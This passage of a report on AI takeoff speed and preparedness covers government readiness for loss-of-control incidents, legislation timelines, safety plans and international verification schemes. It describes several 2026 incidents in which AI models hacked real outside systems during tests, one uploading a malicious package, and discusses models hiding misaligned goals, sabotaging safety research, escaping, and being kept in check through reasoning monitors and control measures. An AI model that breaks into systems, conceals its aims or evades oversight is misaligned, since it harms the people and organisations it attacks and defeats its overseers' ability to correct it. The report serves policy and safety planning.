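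The games don't show that every real company would refuse to wait. The rules reward teams for reaching the goal, and players don't protect their own money or safety by holding back. The facilitators designed the game, judged the moves and drew the lessons from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules may also account for some of the slowness, because they limit governments to two actions in two years, and real governments can do more. The thefts are better evidence because they show that, whatever the players' motives, a careful plan can fail when the planners neglect security.

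### How ready governments are

Studies of real institutions have found some of the same gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI. It found no agreement on which abilities could lead to such an incident or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The European officials still lacked a clear threshold and relied on developers in exercises published a year later, so neither problem had been solved, at least in those three countries.

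Emergency planners in other fields prepare before they know what form a threat will take. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the American federal government, applies methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to three AI scenarios, including loss of control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. This listing gives officials a reason to prepare, but it is weak evidence that they could contain an AI.

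*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the second kind, the only useful measures are ones that people took beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. During a fast takeoff, time spent debating thresholds could turn an incident of the first kind into the second. A government might be able to contain an AI at great cost in the first week but not a month later, after the AI had gained resources or helped to build a more capable successor.

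### Two real tests in 2026

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before the fixes were in place. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026).

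By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). Website owners therefore had five days at most between the release of the fixes and the first confirmed break-ins.

The response was quick because few people had to agree on it. PHP's developers could change the code, and each website's owner could install the new version or restrict access in the meantime. Nobody needed to know who might attack. The owners themselves carried out something close to the targeted shutdown that RAND's players wanted. A rogue AI would be harder to deal with. Installing a corrected version of PHP closes the flaw, but researchers have no comparable fix for an AI that pursues the wrong goals.

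Hurried repairs also cause failures. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026), reported on outages at companies and government agencies between November 11 and 17. Neither the government nor the companies had evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. But the US director of national intelligence attributed one, at the National Security Agency, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If AI found such flaws every week during a takeoff, defenders would repeatedly have to choose between leaving a flaw open and risking an outage.

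Incidents in the summer of 2026 tested detection and disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

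Anthropic disclosed the four incidents between July 30 and September 9. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar one. The Indian Express then reported a case at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). About six weeks after the first of these disclosures, the public could see that three leading developers had the same problem. Most of the news came from the companies whose tests had gone wrong, although British government testers reported a separate case involving Claude.

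New laws should speed up reporting of the most serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and that, from January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't help if the developer hasn't noticed it.

These incidents are weak evidence about containment. Anthropic's account describes models recklessly pursuing their tasks rather than trying to stay at large. Stopping the test was enough to end the intrusion, an option the players in Robot Insurgency did not have.

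### How long laws and commitments take

New rules take months or years, much longer than the days needed for emergency fixes. The fastest recent example in AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration and leading AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

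Legislation is slower. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

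The table shows how much of a takeoff would remain once each measure took effect, if work on it began on the first day. Takeoff here means the period from when AI can readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks until AGI.

| Measure | Clock starts | Takes effect | Months taken | Left of a 6-month takeoff | Left of a 2-year takeoff | Left of a 5-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: safety teams and auditors | Signing, September 2026 | End of December 2026 | 3 | 3 months | 21 months | 57 months |
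| White House accord: standards for internal controls | Signing, September 2026 | End of January 2027 | 4 | 2 months | 20 months | 56 months |
| California's SB 53: published safety plans and incident reports | Bill, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | None | 12 months | 48 months |
| EU ban on apps that create fake nude images | Proposed amendment, November 2025 | December 2026 | 12 | None | 12 months | 48 months |
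| Illinois audits | Signing, July 2026 | 2028 | 17 or more | None | 7 months at most | 43 months at most |
| New York's RAISE Act: published safety plans and incident reports | Bill, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | None | 2 months | 38 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 | None | None | None |

Only the accord fits into six months, and it achieves little in that time. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet audited anything. The commitments are also voluntary, which helps explain their speed. The timelines for the accord and the Illinois audits start at signing, so they exclude the time spent negotiating the accord and passing the bill.

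Even a two-year takeoff gives most of these laws little time to work. In Davidson's simulation with the lower training requirement, the median takeoff in the general economy lasted 1.7 years, or about 20 months. A law that moved as fast as California's would be in force for the last eight months, and one that moved as fast as New York's would take effect two months after the takeoff ended. Both figures assume that legislators recognise the takeoff on the day it starts. The European exercises suggest that officials could spend much of the first months arguing about whether anything unusual was happening.

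Legislators can save time by attaching a narrow measure to an amendment already under discussion. The EU's ban on apps that make fake nudes took about a year this way, while the main duties of the Act being amended will have taken more than six years. A ministry that already has the power to inspect AI companies would need no new law and could send inspectors within days.

Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute, argues that lasting international rules are more often made in response to a disaster than in anticipation of one, and that an AI crisis could briefly make cooperation possible. Its examples include the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attack.

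Chernobyl shows how uneven that acceleration can be. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents was in force six months later. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges countries to regulate their own power plants, came into force only in 1996. It is much easier for countries to agree to report accidents than to agree on how to prevent them. If a comparable AI disaster began a six-month takeoff, a notification treaty agreed as quickly would take effect just as the takeoff ended.

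The examples also come from disasters that did lead to new rules, so they can't show how often a disaster leads to none. And Chernobyl was hard to hide. Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days after the accident, before Moscow admitted it had happened. An AI that speeds up research inside a company emits nothing that a neighbouring country could measure as easily.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines had behind them

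The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of people doing in under a year what normally takes many. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2. The previous fastest vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years.

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health took only days to design their vaccine, settling on it by January 13, because much of the science already existed. Researchers had spent decades learning to use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins, and had found in 2005 how to stop it from provoking a harmful immune reaction. Researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that a vaccine needs. Regulators and hospitals also knew how to run large trials.

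Testing and manufacturing took most of the year. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March, and trials with tens of thousands of people began in late July. Companies overlapped stages they would normally have run one after another. Governments ordered doses and paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away.

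This success looks less reassuring when compared with the speed of a possible AI takeoff. Six months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, the large vaccine trials had not yet started. After two years, about half the world's people had completed a first course of vaccination. So even with the science ready and almost unlimited money, vaccines would have arrived too late for a six-month emergency, though they could reach billions of people within two years.

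The comparison also makes AI safety look easier than it is. Vaccine developers had a well-understood target in the spike protein and could measure success by counting cases. In the main Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. Safety researchers have no agreed equivalent measure. A model may behave well in a test because it has good aims or because it has recognised that it is being tested, and a method that works on one model may fail on its successor.

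Lockdowns in the spring of 2020 also made infections double more slowly in many countries, which gave hospitals and vaccine makers more time. More contagious variants appeared later, but work on vaccines did not make the virus spread faster. AI systems that help safety researchers, however, can also speed up AI development by helping to build the next, more capable model. The equivalent of a lockdown would require companies to hold back deliberately.

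If nobody slows AI development, more changes during a response of the same length as takeoff continues. In the earlier example of accelerating research, research speed doubles in ten weeks, then in seven, then in about five. If a government needs three months to respond, research would become 2.7 times as fast during its first response. During a second three-month response started right after the first, research would speed up by a further factor of seven. To limit that speedup to 2.7 times again, the government would have to finish the second response in about eight weeks.

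## Which preparations to make before the outcome is known

A legislature that can't pass a law during a six-month takeoff can pass one beforehand, but without knowing when or how abruptly advanced AI will arrive. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* against waiting until that becomes clear, because the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, and by then only the crudest responses will be possible. Planners therefore need measures that are worth having in several futures.

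### Four tests for a preparation

A measure that takes too long to set up won't be ready when it is needed. Some measures do nothing until somebody recognises that takeoff has begun, so they fail if the warning comes late. Others lose their value if AI takes another fifteen years to arrive, because chips age and trained staff leave. Planners may also be wrong, so it matters whether they can undo a measure.

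| Measure | Time to set up | Does it depend on warning? | Worth if AI comes late | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Months for basic steps, years for the strongest protection | No | High, with regular upgrades | Yes, apart from the money spent |
| Outside access to companies' internal measurements | Weeks by agreement, a year or more by law | No, it provides the warning | High | Yes, though nobody can take back a leaked secret |
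| Emergency contacts and powers | Weeks for contacts, a year or more for powers | Yes, to use them | High if officials keep practising | Contacts easily, powers often not |
| Agreed triggers for action | Months | No, but they need good measurements | Moderate, since definitions go out of date | Yes, but false alarms cost credibility |
| Ready safety techniques | Months to a few years | No | Moderate, higher if they work on new kinds of AI | Yes |
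| Computing power reserved for defence | Months | Yes | Low for chips, higher for investments | Mostly, by renting or selling it |
| Training new researchers | Two to six years | No | Very high | Only partly, since people have built careers on it |
| International agreements | One or two years for the technology, often longer for the treaty | Probably, to get governments to sign | High | Yes on paper, but chips may have piled up |

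The entries are rough judgements, and a determined company or ministry could finish some preparations faster than listed. Giving outsiders access to measurements comes closest to passing every test. Training researchers is almost useless if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, but it may be the best item in the table if that happens in 2040.

The measures also depend on one another. A trigger achieves little if nobody outside the company can tell whether AI has reached it, and a foundation without a trigger may release its reserved computing power too early or too late. A government with time for only one new measure should probably start with access.

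### What people can't leave until takeoff

Some people see little point in preparing for anything except alignment. They argue that if superintelligence does what people want, it can solve the other problems, and if it doesn't, those problems won't matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some kinds of work. For example, searching for new drugs by hand makes little difference once AI can do it far better.

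They reject relying on later AI for help where the danger would come first. For example, a small group might use AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country or a company. The superintelligence that could later have restored the balance of power would then belong to that group.

Delays in human institutions are another exception. Political terms last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months. People in charge during takeoff will also rely partly on what they learned before it. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best AI models available to the public. Suppose a ministry needs six months to approve a new model. In a one-year takeoff, it would go without AI advice for the first half of the transition, then get advice from a model that was six months old.

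Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The argument about motives is sound, but the promise would do little unless the loser could enforce it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making it credible would be very hard. A fast takeoff leaves less time to solve that problem after the leader becomes obvious.

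### A plan for companies with little time

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Hobbhahn, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, imagines an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. He found no published plan detailed enough to give such a company. His own draft plan assumes that safety research produces no major breakthrough, governments sign no major treaty and companies keep racing.

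The draft has two minimum goals. First, the company must stop anyone from stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and protect its research secrets. Second, it must ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against the company, or at least that it could not succeed if it were.

Hobbhahn wants companies to reach the fourth of RAND's five security levels by the time AI can replace a top researcher. A company at that level could stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached even the third level, because they were not yet secure against current AI agents, though it thought their model weights might be better protected than their other secrets. Hobbhahn thinks companies probably couldn't meet all the fifth level's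 requirements within two or three years. Companies therefore have to start improving security well before any trigger, especially if a Superhuman AI Researcher may arrive in 2027.

Hobbhahn's choice of safety techniques depends on whether people can still read an AI's reasoning. Today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary text, and he would keep it that way even if this doubled the cost of normal uses and made high-stakes ones five times as expensive. As long as the text accurately reflects why a model acts, other programs can monitor it for signs of deception, and this would be the company's main defence. If the text stops being reliable, the company would rely mainly on "control", which means arranging an AI's work so that it can do little damage even if it is trying to. Monitoring might stop working if AI models are designed differently, so control is probably the better preparation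 for a world where AI comes late.

One reader objected that Hobbhahn's plan leaves out everything that might make governments act. Another doubted that omitting any single item would very likely lead to catastrophe, since readable reasoning and good monitoring might be enough for the first such system. Hobbhahn conceded that he had meant only that the risk would be higher than he thinks humanity should accept. This weaker claim makes the plan more useful to a short-staffed company, which can do the most valuable items first instead of giving up when it can't do them all.

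Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), he says a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test a model, fix it and move on. They may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a model in a different way. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem even in a decade, though he thinks a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years.

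### Turning AI workers to defence

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra proposed that once AI has automated AI research, companies should move as much of its labour as they can from building better AI, which makes takeoff fast, to protecting people from what follows. The AI could work on alignment, repair software flaws before attackers find them, detect new pathogens and help rival governments reach agreements.

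This requires a period of at least six months or so in which AI is very useful but not yet uncontrollable, and people have to notice when it begins. AI must also be good at more than AI research. Cotra hopes companies could use AIs that do AI research to train models in the other skills needed. And people have to trust the results, since an AI with bad aims could sabotage vaccine research as easily as alignment research.

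Cotra thinks the plan would most likely fail because companies wouldn't carry it out. A company whose AIs do the work of 100,000 people might assign only 100 people's worth of that labor to safety. The leading companies all say they will use AI to help make later AI safe, but she knows of none that has committed a particular share of its AI labor to this. She would like them to raise that share steadily as models improve, because a large corporation under pressure from competitors is unlikely to raise it suddenly.

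Some defensive work has to happen earlier because AI may be slow to help with it. An AI might design excellent protective equipment long before it could run the factories needed to make ten billion pieces of it, so Cotra considers stockpiles of equipment and vaccines good candidates for early spending.

Foundations would need computing power just when everyone else wants it too. A foundation could own chips, rent them out in normal times and use them for defensive research during takeoff. It could also hold shares in chip makers, which would probably rise along with the price of computing. Neither helps if AI companies refuse to sell access to their best models, so a foundation that buys chips should also negotiate for models to run on them.

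A foundation's own procedures could also be slow. At Coefficient Giving, where Cotra used to make grants, a junior employee's proposal may need as many as four levels of approval. Wiblin, who interviewed her, imagined a foundation hesitating for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm, and Cotra found that entirely plausible. A board could agree in advance to release a tenth of the money, $1 billion, at an early warning sign and more as evidence accumulates. This would limit the loss if the first alarm were false and help the foundation learn to spend on that scale.

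### A year before takeoff and a year during it

Cotra's example compares a year gained before takeoff with a year gained during it. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, so each extra year before takeoff provides 1,000 person-years of research. During takeoff, those people keep working and AI workers join them. An extra year then provides 1,100 person-years if a company assigns 100 of its 100,000 AI workers to safety, and 11,000 if it assigns 10,000.

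An extra year of takeoff allows more safety research, but it also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model and the model more time to escape. With only 100 AI workers on safety, the added risk might easily outweigh the added research. Prolonging takeoff is therefore most valuable when companies have already committed a large share of their AI workers to safety. Ministries usually gain more from an extra year before takeoff.

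Policies differ in which kind of year they provide. In this invented example, takeoff would otherwise start in three years and last for one:

| Policy | Lead time | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 years | 1 year |
| Delay everything by a year, including chip production | 4 years | 1 year |
| Delay AI development by a year while chips pile up | 4 years | Less than 1 year |
| Slow development once takeoff begins | 3 years | 2 years |
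| Start takeoff a year sooner without changing when it ends | 2 years | 2 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the approach in the last row. If companies improve their algorithms faster now, fewer easy improvements will remain for AI researchers to find later, so the fastest part of takeoff should be slower. But this leaves less time to prepare, and it fails completely if the faster start also makes the end of takeoff come sooner.

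One of Kokotajlo's proposals could either delay takeoff or lengthen it, depending on when it takes effect. Companies would have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, so the rule would cut its research computing to about 40% of what it would otherwise be. If its total computing keeps growing fourfold a year, research computing would return to its old level in about eight months and then keep rising. If the rule were imposed well before takeoff, it would therefore add at most about eight months of lead time and would not lengthen takeoff.

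A government could instead keep the rule in reserve until takeoff starts. If takeoff would otherwise last six months and progress is proportional to research computing, the rule would extend it to about eleven months. That proportionality is plausible once AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments. Safety researchers would probably prefer those five extra months to eight months before takeoff. But the legislature would have to pass the rule early, officials would have to recognise takeoff when it began, and inspectors would have to catch any company that disguised its research as work for customers.

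Cotra would go much further. If clear evidence showed that AI was about to go from automating AI research to vastly surpassing people within a year, she would want that transition to take ten or twenty years instead. She prefers slow, continuous progress to a long pause followed by a jump, because people could keep learning from each slightly better system and using it for defence.

### Slowing down by agreement

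The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes how governments might gain that much time. It is a year-by-year scenario like *AI 2027*, but is meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the recommended course, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development that would otherwise have produced superintelligence in 2030. They pause in the mid-2030s at AI that matches the best human experts, and build superintelligence only in 2040.

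Kokotajlo summarises the proposed international agreement in four principles. Countries would forbid runaway AI research at machine speed. Companies would publish what they do in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Many companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, so nobody would get an overwhelming lead. If the agreement collapsed, each side would be able to destroy the computing power that the other had built since signing. To make that possible without a war, the United States might put new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada.

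Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He expects the first verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the technology would take one or two years to develop. Plan A mostly provides time to adjust, but only if engineers use the lead time to build the equipment. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, governments in the scenario hurriedly make a crude temporary deal and improve it later. Even the crude deal would work better if tested devices were ready to install.

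Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Those odds make it unwise to rely on the plan as the only defence. Building verification equipment could still be worthwhile, because it costs little compared with the data centres and negotiators could use it for other agreements.

Davidson raises a more fundamental difficulty in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). While countries hold back under an international agreement, chips accumulate, and researchers publish powerful algorithms that an international body then forbids companies to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could use both at once. Davidson calculates that takeoff would go 25 times as fast if the agreement failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. A transition that would have taken a year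 could then take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. More companies and countries could also start such a transition.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that extra chips can't speed up every step. Researchers would still have to wait a week for an experiment that takes a week. This makes a takeoff of less than a day doubtful, but one of five weeks would be bad enough. Destroying the new data centres would remove much of the extra computing power, but researchers would still know the algorithms. Keeping dangerous algorithms secret would reduce the problem, but it would also reduce the openness that is supposed to let each side trust the other. Until someone resolves that conflict, Plan A is less reversible than its fourth principle suggests.

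Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he regretted a scenario in which little of importance happens before the deal with China. Serious rules at home might be easier to pass and might make a deal more likely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. That is plausible as long as Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress, but a long American slowdown would give them time to become less dependent.

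### If change is slow after all

Measures for a sudden takeoff can do harm in a gradual one. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten worried that Plan A would needlessly hold back useful inventions if AI was never going to improve itself quickly, and one wished the plan had considered a world where self-improvement stalls. The critic Séb Krier objected that Plan A "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the opposite is true. A slower takeoff would leave more time for trial and error, but a treaty that fixed the details for ten years would make that time harder to use.

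Much of this delay depends on how governments write the rule. A ban until 2035 lasts the same number of years however fast AI would have advanced. A speed limit causes little delay if AI is already advancing more slowly than the limit. Cotra noticed that people who disagree bitterly about AI policy may want similar speeds. Some who fear AI expect it to transform society in one year and want the change to take ten, while some who favor faster development expect it to take 50 or 100 years and want 35. A limit that made the change take at least ten years would satisfy the first group without affecting the second, if inspectors could measure the speed.

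*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to act later. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes steps of this kind. It wants Congress to require openness about the risks of automated AI research and to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year. That is less than 0.01% of the AI industry's capital spending, so the loss would be small if takeoff never came.

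Building capacity is a good choice for officials who can't predict the speed of takeoff, but capacity alone doesn't gain them time. Even an agency with excellent staff could only observe a six-month takeoff if it had no power to slow a company. The agency also needs rules, written in advance, that take effect when it finds certain evidence.

### Triggers, false alarms and emergency powers

When each advance is modest, people may never agree that anything unusual has begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a threshold that marks the start, such as AI doing 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Such a rule could have helped the European officials who spent their exercise debating whether they faced an emergency.

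This trigger may already have been met. A straight line fitted to Anthropic's estimates of the share of its research that Claude leads reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it around October 2026. METR's guess for January 2026 already ranged up to 50%. These figures measure slightly different things, so the people who agree on a trigger also have to agree on who measures it and how.

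Even a good trigger gives false alarms. Suppose it goes off in 90% of the years when takeoff starts and 10% of the years when it doesn't. If takeoff has a 20% chance of starting in a given year, 69% of alarms are real, but if the chance is 5%, only 32% are. An action that does three times as much good in a real emergency as harm in a false one is worth taking whenever the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being real. Asking companies for daily reports easily meets that standard, but ordering every large data centre to shut down may not.

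False alarms also make people less willing to respond the next time. Ord's worry about people who name a year applies even to *AI 2027*, though *AI 2027* presents its story as only one possible scenario. Officials can reduce this effect by publishing a range of dates and by planning small, temporary actions in response to early signs. If a ministry has said beforehand that it expects one alarm in three to be real, two false alarms don't prove it incompetent.

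Emergency contacts cost almost nothing and are easy to drop later. A hotline between Washington and Moscow would have been most useful during the Cuban missile crisis, but they set one up only the following year, in 1963. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions, believed that the United States would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within a day.

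Emergency powers are more dangerous because a president who could take control of AI companies to stop a rogue system could also use the companies' AI against political opponents. A reader of *AI 2040* thought an American government might take over the companies under existing law before it negotiated with China. Powers like these are also hard to repeal. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks and set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

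Expiry dates help, but legislators shouldn't rely on them alone. A safer law might let officials inspect a company and order it to stop, but not let them run its AI. It might also require a court or the legislature to approve any extension within days. Legislators should write these limits before anyone knows who would benefit from breaking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that nearly all Americans would agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but that this agreement will weaken once particular people see a chance to gain.

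### Ord's case for broad timelines

A planner still has to decide how much of this work to aim at each date. Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and many are themselves very uncertain. His own 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred.

Even forecasters known for early dates spread their estimates widely. Ord takes a forecast that Kokotajlo has since revised and divides it by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI matching top experts arrives during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On these figures, someone who planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

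Ord would put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone suggests, because the world would be least prepared for it. He would also keep long projects going, such as founding research fields and training students. Hundreds of people worked in AI governance by 2026, but when Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by the term. If Dafoe had decided there was no time to start the field, governments would now have far fewer specialists to call on for an early transition.

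Long projects should rely less on present conditions. For example, a programme meant to matter in 2036 shouldn't depend on friendship with one company's chief executive or on the current design of AI models. Ord adds that people planning for late arrival should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now holds power.

Ord's argument is strongest against plans that ignore part of the range of possible arrival dates. It is weaker as a guide to exactly how to divide preparations across that range, because two people can both have broad distributions and still differ greatly about the next two years. For instance, someone who accepts the newer forecast from Lifland and colleagues should hedge more towards late arrival than Ord does, since their main plan already assumes early arrival.

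### Dividing the work

No one person has to prepare for every outcome. Someone who splits the week between crisis plans and a doctorate may do both badly, but a funder can support one person who specializes in crisis planning and another who is doing a doctorate.

Consider a funder with $100 million who accepts the probabilities in the earlier invented example, including the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, and whose projects do three times as much good in fast takeoffs. The earlier calculation then divides the money as follows:

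| World | Amount | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | $35 million | Security, monitoring, crisis contacts and measurements that existing teams can improve within months |
| Early and slow | $5 million | Preparing safety researchers to use AI workers |
| Late and fast | $32 million | Verification technology, treaties and tested emergency rules |
| Late and slow | $28 million | Training, new institutions and basic research |

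The categories overlap, since verification devices that engineers start building now might be ready for an early transition. The funder should look first for projects that serve several worlds. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes one way to find them. At a workshop in July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, unions and other organisations considered two very different futures and worked backwards to find actions worth taking that year in either case. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers several futures to plan against. Workshops are good at finding measures that suit several futures, but they can miss one that is vital in only one future, so the funder should also ask specialists on each world how they would spend the money.

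A government can divide the work in the same way. One office could run crisis exercises and keep contacts current while another measures AI progress. The foreign ministry could prepare agreements, and the research council could train people for the 2030s. Each office needs its own budget, or whichever one is handling an emergency will take staff from the others.

### What should change the division

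Planners should use evidence about when advanced AI will arrive to shift effort between early and late scenarios, and evidence about takeoff mostly to choose what kind of work to do within each.

| New evidence | What it suggests | Where to put more effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents become reliable at the research tasks they now do worst | Faster takeoff in AI research | Security, monitoring and emergency rules |
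| More AI labour stops speeding up research because experiments lack chips | Slower takeoff | AI-assisted safety research and ordinary legislation |
| Progress speeds up mainly because companies hire more people | Earlier arrival, but not faster takeoff | Projects that finish within two years |
| Growth in computing power slows sharply | Later arrival | Training and new institutions |
| Companies keep much better models than they release | Less public warning | Access to internal measurements |

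How much plans change should depend on how strong the evidence is. If a funder gives early arrival a 40% chance, a result that is three times as likely if AI is coming early as if it isn't raises that chance to 67%. A result that is only 1.2 times as likely raises it to 44%, which hardly justifies moving anyone.

If funders change course after every impressive new model, the research centres they drop won't have time to produce anything, and the staff may not come back when forecasts of advanced AI move later again. A funder can avoid much of this by redirecting new money first and leaving existing grants alone until their next review. The exception is when there is strong evidence that takeoff has begun, because a project that needs three more years may then have no chance to finish. Its unfinished results might still be useful to AI researchers, as Nesov argues, so the staff should spend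 their last months writing down what they know.
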